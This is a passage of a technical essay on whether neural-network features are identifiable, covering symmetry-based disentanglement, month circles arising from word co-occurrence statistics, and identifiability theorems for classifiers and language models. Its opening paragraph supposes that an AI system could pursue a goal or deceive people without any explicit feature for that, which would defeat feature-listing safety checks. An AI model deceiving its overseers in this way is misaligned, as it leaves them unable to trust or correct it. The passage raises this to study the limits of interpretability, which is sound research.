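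It is harder to answer if an ability comes from thousands of rules of thumb with no simpler algorithm behind them. Every accurate description might be almost as long as the network, and a search for a variable that represents the ability would find nothing. This matters for plans to make AI systems safe by listing their features and checking each one, which Smith thinks assume that everything important is explicit. A system could behave as if it had a goal, or deceive people, even if no part of its activations served as a variable for that goal or for deception.

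## Symmetry and identifiability as sources of unique features

SAEs, compression and interchange interventions often leave several sets of features that fit the same network about equally well. Information from outside the network might single out one set. Some researchers use the transformations that are possible in the world, such as moving an object or changing its colour. Others study identifiability, which concerns which hidden factors behind the data an ideal learner could recover, and how precisely.

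### An object on a looped grid

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the first approach with one object on a grid. The object can move horizontally or vertically and change colour in steps around a colour wheel. If it moves off one edge, it reappears at the opposite edge. With four columns, four rows and four colours, this world has 64 states.

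The possible changes form a group, which means that making one change after another is also a possible change, doing nothing counts as a change, and every change can be undone. For example, one step left or three more steps right will undo one step right. A group's action is the effect its changes have on a particular kind of thing. A step right acts on the grid by moving the object, and it can also act on activation space by moving a vector.

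This group splits into three factors: horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes. Every change is a unique combination of one from each factor, and the order doesn't matter. Let $f(w)$ be the network's activation vector for a picture of state $w$. Higgins and colleagues call the representation disentangled if it meets two conditions:

- For every change $g$, $f(g\cdot w)=g\cdot f(w)$. Moving the object and then computing the vector gives the same result as computing the vector and then moving it.
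- Activation space splits into one part for each factor, and each factor changes only its own part.

The parts are then the features. They can have any number of dimensions, and the definition doesn't restrict how a change moves the vector within its part. Higgins and colleagues trained an image model on this kind of world and found roughly one coordinate each for column, row and colour. A step right added a fixed amount to the column coordinate and didn't change the other two. But the coordinate lay on a line, so it didn't capture the fact that repeated steps right lead back to the starting column.

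A separate, linear version of the definition requires every change to act on its part as a matrix. A single coordinate then can't represent the four columns. In one dimension, a matrix is just multiplication by a number $m$. Four steps right return the object to its starting point, so $m^4=1$ and $m$ is 1 or −1, which allows at most two different values. Two coordinates are enough, with the columns at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A step right is then a quarter turn:

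$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Representing the whole world takes three such circles, in six dimensions. The linear version therefore gives a reason for a looped feature to occupy a plane. Some later work, such as *Learning Group Structure and Disentangled Representations of Dynamical Environments* (2020), uses the linear version as the definition.

### What the symmetry definition excludes

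Neither version requires a feature to be one-dimensional, to scale with intensity or to be read out linearly. But if the parts are subspaces, the activation vector is the sum of its components in them, so both versions keep additivity. The lookup table with 1,024 unrelated vectors therefore fails. The half-turn code, in which changing a cube to an egg reverses the colour vector, also fails because shape and colour act on the same plane. Higgins and colleagues explicitly exclude products of this kind, so their definition rejects some composed codes as well as codes that assign arbitrary points.

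They also allow activation space to split merely as a set of points, and this brings back the triviality problem. If $f$ is one-to-one, we can define the action on a vector $z$ as

$$g\cdot z=f\big(g\cdot f^{-1}(z)\big),$$

which looks up the state, changes it, and looks up the new vector. Every lookup table passes under this reading.

For the week, the natural change is "one day later". Of the 360 ways to arrange the days evenly around a circle, only three allow a single rotation to take every day to the next: the calendar order, the order that takes every second day, and the order that takes every third day. So the linear version rules out all but two of the scrambled weeks, and one of those two starts Monday, Wednesday, Friday. It also doesn't help with sets of days. A shift of one day turns the weekend into Sunday and Monday, so neither "weekend" nor "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" is a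 feature in its own right.

### Choosing how to split the group

A representation is disentangled only relative to a particular split of the group, and the same group can often be split in several ways. For example, horizontal and vertical moves could be two factors, or we could merge them into one factor for position. Higgins and colleagues note that a loop may also split into smaller loops, but their example, a loop of four, is wrong because the lengths of the smaller loops must share no common factor. The loop of twelve months splits into a loop of three and a loop of four, so the remainders after dividing the month's number by 3 and by 4 could be two features. The loop of seven weekdays can't be split because seven is prime.

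A split can even mix properties. On the grid, we could take "step right" as one basic change and "step right and change colour" as another. Together they still produce every combination of column and colour, but the corresponding features are colour and the column number minus the colour number, which nobody would propose as a feature. Higgins and colleagues describe such splits as possible but unnatural, and assume the right one is given. They suggest that an agent could discover it by acting on the world and noticing what stays the same. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) makes the stronger claim that interaction is necessary.

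Sometimes the group does determine whether something is one feature or several. For example, an object's orientation in space can't be split into independent rotations about three axes, because turning the object 90° about one axis and then 90° about another gives a different result from doing so in the opposite order. Orientation therefore has to be a single feature. Unlike the result of Engels and colleagues' test of irreducibility, this conclusion doesn't depend on how often each orientation occurs in the data.

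Language is harder to treat this way. The dates in a text can shift by a month or a year, but it isn't clear what reversible change corresponds to a feature for security vulnerabilities in code, apart from adding and removing them.

### Symmetry in the statistics of language

For features that do have a natural shift, the symmetry may come from the text itself. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, counted how often pairs of words occur near each other in English Wikipedia. For months, the result depended mostly on the time between them. January and March are related in about the same way as June and August. In symbols, if $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities, then

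$$P_{ij}=P_iP_j\,C\big(\text{distance between } i \text{ and } j\big).$$

They call this translation symmetry and prove what it implies for simple word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from these counts. In these models, the dot product of two words' vectors approximates how much more often the words occur together than they would by chance, so moving every month forward by one leaves the table of dot products unchanged. The principal components must then be waves, as in the twelve-month example of a PCA artefact.

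If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, the theory also gives the size of each wave. Let $x$ be the time of year, running from −1 to 1. Apart from an overall scale, a month's vector is

$$(a_1\cos\pi x,\;a_1\sin\pi x,\;a_2\cos2\pi x,\;a_2\sin2\pi x,\dots),\qquad a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls off. The first two coordinates trace a circle, and the next two bend it out of its plane. With a decay length of six months ($\sigma=1$) and many closely spaced dates, the circle contains about 59% of the variation and the next pair 16%. Slower waves are always larger, so the most prominent circle has the calendar order. Mendel had complained that the superposition hypothesis doesn't predict this order. The statistics of text do.

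Years don't form a loop, so the theory predicts an open curve with ripples for them. The measured curve has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers so heavily that they break the symmetry. Karkada and colleagues found similar shapes in the language model Gemma 2 2B, although their proofs apply only to word embeddings. They also prove that a linear probe can read a date or a place from the first few waves, and that its error shrinks as it uses more of them. A linear probe should therefore be able to read years even from a rippled curve.

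### Removing the months' direct connections

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes entirely from sentences that mention two months. They replaced every month–month entry in the table with the value for unrelated words, then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. They left "May" out when finding the principal components because it is also a verb. The abstract gives the example of removing every sentence that mentions two months, but the experiment was milder because it kept those sentences' contribution to all the other entries.

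They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. If the time of year affects many words, the months account for only 144 of the many entries that carry the pattern, so changing them hardly affects the largest waves.

A smaller test supports this. With the month–month entries still blanked out, the twelve months and ten seasonal words were enough to recover the calendar order, while the words "one" to "seventeen" were not. This is weaker evidence than the full-vocabulary test, because the method for identifying seasonal words used the order of the months, scoring each word by how strongly its association with them rose and fell once over the calendar year.

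These results make a circle in a network's representations weaker evidence about what the network computes. A word embedding model has a calendar circle even though it does no calendar arithmetic. This fits Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama doesn't add months by moving around the calendar circle.

Even the circle's shape isn't fully determined. Word2vec learns two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context, and its predictions depend only on the dot products between word and context vectors. If we stretch all the word vectors along one axis and shrink the context vectors along it by the same factor, the predictions stay the same, but the circle becomes an ellipse. Karkada and colleagues choose a starting point for training that removes this freedom. We need to know which transformations leave the predictions unchanged to tell which properties of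 a representation aren't arbitrary.

### Why independence isn't enough

In the classic identifiability problem, an unknown function mixes independent hidden factors, such as an object's size and colour, to produce the data, and the task is to recover the factors from the data. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that if the mixing function can be non-linear, infinitely many sets of independent factors can explain the same data.

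Two correlated quantities, such as height and weight, can be converted into independent ones in more than one way. We can replace height with its percentile in the population, and weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The two percentiles are independent, and together they determine the original height and weight. We could equally start with weight and then rank each person's height among people of the same weight. This gives a different pair of independent factors, and the data give no reason to prefer either pair.

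A rotated Gaussian shows that the problem remains even when the true factors are independent from the start. Suppose $s_1$ and $s_2$ are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is proportional to $e^{-(s_1^2+s_2^2)/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the centre, so a rotation doesn't change it. The rotated factors

$$u=\frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt2}$$

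are therefore also independent, with the same distribution. A model that first undoes the rotation and then applies the true mixing function generates exactly the same data from $u$ and $v$ as the true process does from $s_1$ and $s_2$.

This also holds for factors that aren't Gaussian, because a non-linear function can make them Gaussian. Suppose both factors are uniform between 0 and 1. We can convert each to a Gaussian value, rotate, and convert back. The point (0.84, 0.84) becomes (0.92, 0.50), and (0.84, 0.50) becomes (0.76, 0.76). The new factors are also independent and uniform, but changing only the second original factor changes both of them.

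Locatello and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2019. Any set of independent factors has infinitely many alternatives with the same distribution in which every new factor depends on every old one. Higgins and colleagues summarise the result as showing that disentangled representations cannot be learned without supervision unless the model or the data introduce some bias.

The linear representation hypothesis (LRH) would be a useful inductive bias. If the mixing is linear and invertible and at most one factor is Gaussian, independence determines the factors, apart from their order, sign and scale. But we can't use this result to test the LRH, because the result assumes that the mixing is linear.

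### Recovering factors with extra information

Observing something that changes the factors' distribution, such as the time or a label, can make the factors identifiable even when the mixing is non-linear. Suppose the variance of $s_2$ rises from 1 to 4 in summer while that of $s_1$ stays at 1. In winter, $u$ and $v$ are still independent. In summer, their correlation is −0.6, so they can't be the true factors. With enough variation of this kind, we can recover each factor up to a separate invertible function. We might find the cube of the temperature instead of the temperature, but not a mixture of temperature and brightness.

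Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, extend this line of work to ordinary classifiers. They make the following assumptions:

- The hidden factors form a vector $z$ of length 1 in $d$ dimensions.
- Each class $c$ has its own vector $v_c$ of length 1, and the factors of its members cluster around it with a density proportional to $e^{\kappa v_c\cdot z}$. A larger $\kappa$ means a tighter cluster.
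- The class vectors are numerous and varied enough to span the space.
- A continuous, one-to-one function turns $z$ into the observed input $x$.

The classifier computes a $d$-dimensional vector $f(x)$, scores each class by a dot product $w_c\cdot f(x)$, and turns the scores into probabilities. Cross-entropy, the usual training objective, is higher when the correct class gets a lower probability. Reizinger and colleagues prove that if the classifier minimises cross-entropy perfectly, $f(x)$ is a linear function of $z$.

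The main step is short. A perfect classifier gives the true odds of one class against another. If the classes are equally common, and if we absorb the scale of the scores into the weights, the logarithms of the odds satisfy

$$(w_c-w_{c'})\cdot f(x)=\kappa\,(v_c-v_{c'})\cdot z .$$

This holds for every pair of classes. Since the differences between class vectors span the space, the equations determine $z$ as a linear function of $f(x)$. This function is invertible because $z$ and $f(x)$ have the same number of dimensions and $z$ can point in any direction.

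In simulations with five-dimensional factors and 100 classes, a linear map from the classifier's vectors explained 99.8% of the variance in the true factors. This fell to 82.1% with 20 dimensions and to 65.5% with very tight clusters, even though both cases met the assumptions. Replacing the assumed distribution with a normal one barely changed the result (99.6%), but a Laplace distribution lowered it to 85.4%.

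The evidence from images is less direct. In a dataset of real photographs, the correlation between an object's true and predicted horizontal position was 0.83 for a linear probe on a trained network and 0.14 for one on the raw pixels. The researchers did not compare these results with an untrained network, and they left out periodic factors such as orientation. On ImageNet-X, where people had labelled properties such as texture and shape, linear probes mostly did better than chance, but they could also predict some properties, such as brightness, from untrained networks.

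### Language models that make the same predictions

Nobody knows the true factors behind text, so *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) compares language models with each other instead. It considers models in which the probability of the next token $y$ after a text $x$ is proportional to $e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}$, where $f(x)$ is the model's final activation vector and $g(y)$ is a vector for the token. Standard language models have this form.

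Suppose two models give the same probabilities for every text. Earlier work showed that their final text vectors then differ only by an invertible linear map $M$, with $f(x)=M\tilde f(x)$, if the vectors have the same number of dimensions and both the text vectors and the differences between token vectors span the whole space. The token vectors change to compensate, so the dot products stay the same apart from a constant that cancels out.

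Marconato and colleagues remove both conditions. If all the token vectors have the same second coordinate, for example, then the second coordinate of $f(x)$ adds the same amount to every token's score. This has no effect on the probabilities, so another model could store anything there. They prove that two models make the same predictions exactly when the parts of their vectors that affect the dot products differ by an invertible linear map. This part has the same number of dimensions in any two models that make the same predictions, so the predictions determine that number.

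This makes some linear properties shared. For instance, the difference between the token vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest", within the part that matters, exactly when

$$\log\frac{p(\text{easy}\mid x)}{p(\text{easiest}\mid x)}=\beta\,\log\frac{p(\text{lucky}\mid x)}{p(\text{luckiest}\mid x)}$$

for every text $x$ and some fixed non-zero $\beta$. The equation mentions only probabilities, so any model with the same predictions must have the same parallel. Outside that part, the vectors can point anywhere.

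The "all or none" theorem covers a property that implies linear probing. A model linearly represents a question such as "Is the text written in English?" if a single linear map, plus a constant, converts the vector for any text into the relevant part of the vector for that text followed by the question. If this holds for one model within that relevant part, it holds for all models with the same predictions. The theorem doesn't show that any model has the property. Marconato and colleagues note that differences between the vectors for random strings of characters could also be parallel, and suggest that the meaningful cases reflect regularities in human text.

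### What the theorems leave open

The theorems differ in how much they determine, which we can see by imagining that the values of some feature lie on a circle.

| Setting | What the result determines | Up to | What the circle could become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors, any mixing | No unique factors | – | Almost any shape |
| Factors that are independent given extra information | Each factor | A separate invertible function for each | A closed loop of another shape |
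| Classifier | The vector of factors | An invertible linear map | An ellipse |
| Next-token predictor, part that affects predictions | The final vector, relative to another model | An invertible linear map | An ellipse |
| Next-token predictor, the rest | Nothing | – | Anything |

A linear map can send (size, colour) to (size + colour, colour). The theorems for classifiers and next-token predictors therefore determine a space but not which directions in it are features. Reizinger and colleagues also prove a tighter result for a related method that gives every training example its own label. If the weight vectors must have length 1, the recovered factors differ from the true ones only by a rotation or reflection and a change of scale. These transformations preserve circles and right angles, but they can still mix size and colour. Identifying the individual axes requires a further assumption,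 such as independence or sparsity.

### Is linearity assumed or derived?

Reizinger and colleagues present their theorem as a possible explanation for the LRH. But their proof uses linearity in two places. The scores are linear in $f(x)$ because people build classifiers that way, and the logarithm of each class's density is linear in $z$, which is an assumption about the world.

Changing the second assumption changes the conclusion. Suppose the hidden factor $z$ is a temperature, and each class has a normal distribution of temperatures with its own mean and variance. The log odds then contain both $z$ and $z^2$. With enough classes and a two-dimensional $f(x)$, the same argument shows that a perfect classifier recovers $(z,z^2)$ up to a linear map and a shift, so its representation of temperature lies on a parabola.

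The theorem also shows only that the coordinates of $z$ can be read out linearly, and does not establish one-dimensionality or intensity scaling. When $d=2$, $z$ lies on a circle because it is assumed to have length 1, so the theorem predicts an ellipse.

For next-token predictors, the linear map between two models' representations follows from the final dot product, without any assumption about the world. This theorem leaves open how either model represents a feature. It holds whether the feature follows a straight line or a sharply bent curve.

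### True factors and the features of one network

Reizinger and colleagues' theorem for classifiers requires the network to have as many dimensions as the hidden vector. Superposition breaks this condition, so the theorem doesn't cover it, although they mention superposition among the observations that their work might explain.

Both theorems also describe ideal cases. Real classifiers don't minimise their objective perfectly, and two separately trained language models never agree exactly. Marconato and colleagues add that their type of model gives every text a non-zero probability, so it can't exactly match a source that never produces some texts.

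The guarantees are also limited to the vector just before the output. Two language models with identical predictions could reach the same final vector through quite different intermediate steps. The Othello-playing network's "mine" and "yours", or the counter in a program's loop, would be in earlier layers, where neither theorem applies.

Even a complete list of the true factors wouldn't determine which features a network has. A network can ignore a factor that doesn't help with its task, merge two factors that always matter together, or use an intermediate result that is not a factor of the data. In the small equality network, for example, the true factors are the four symbols, but the later layers use only whether each pair matches.
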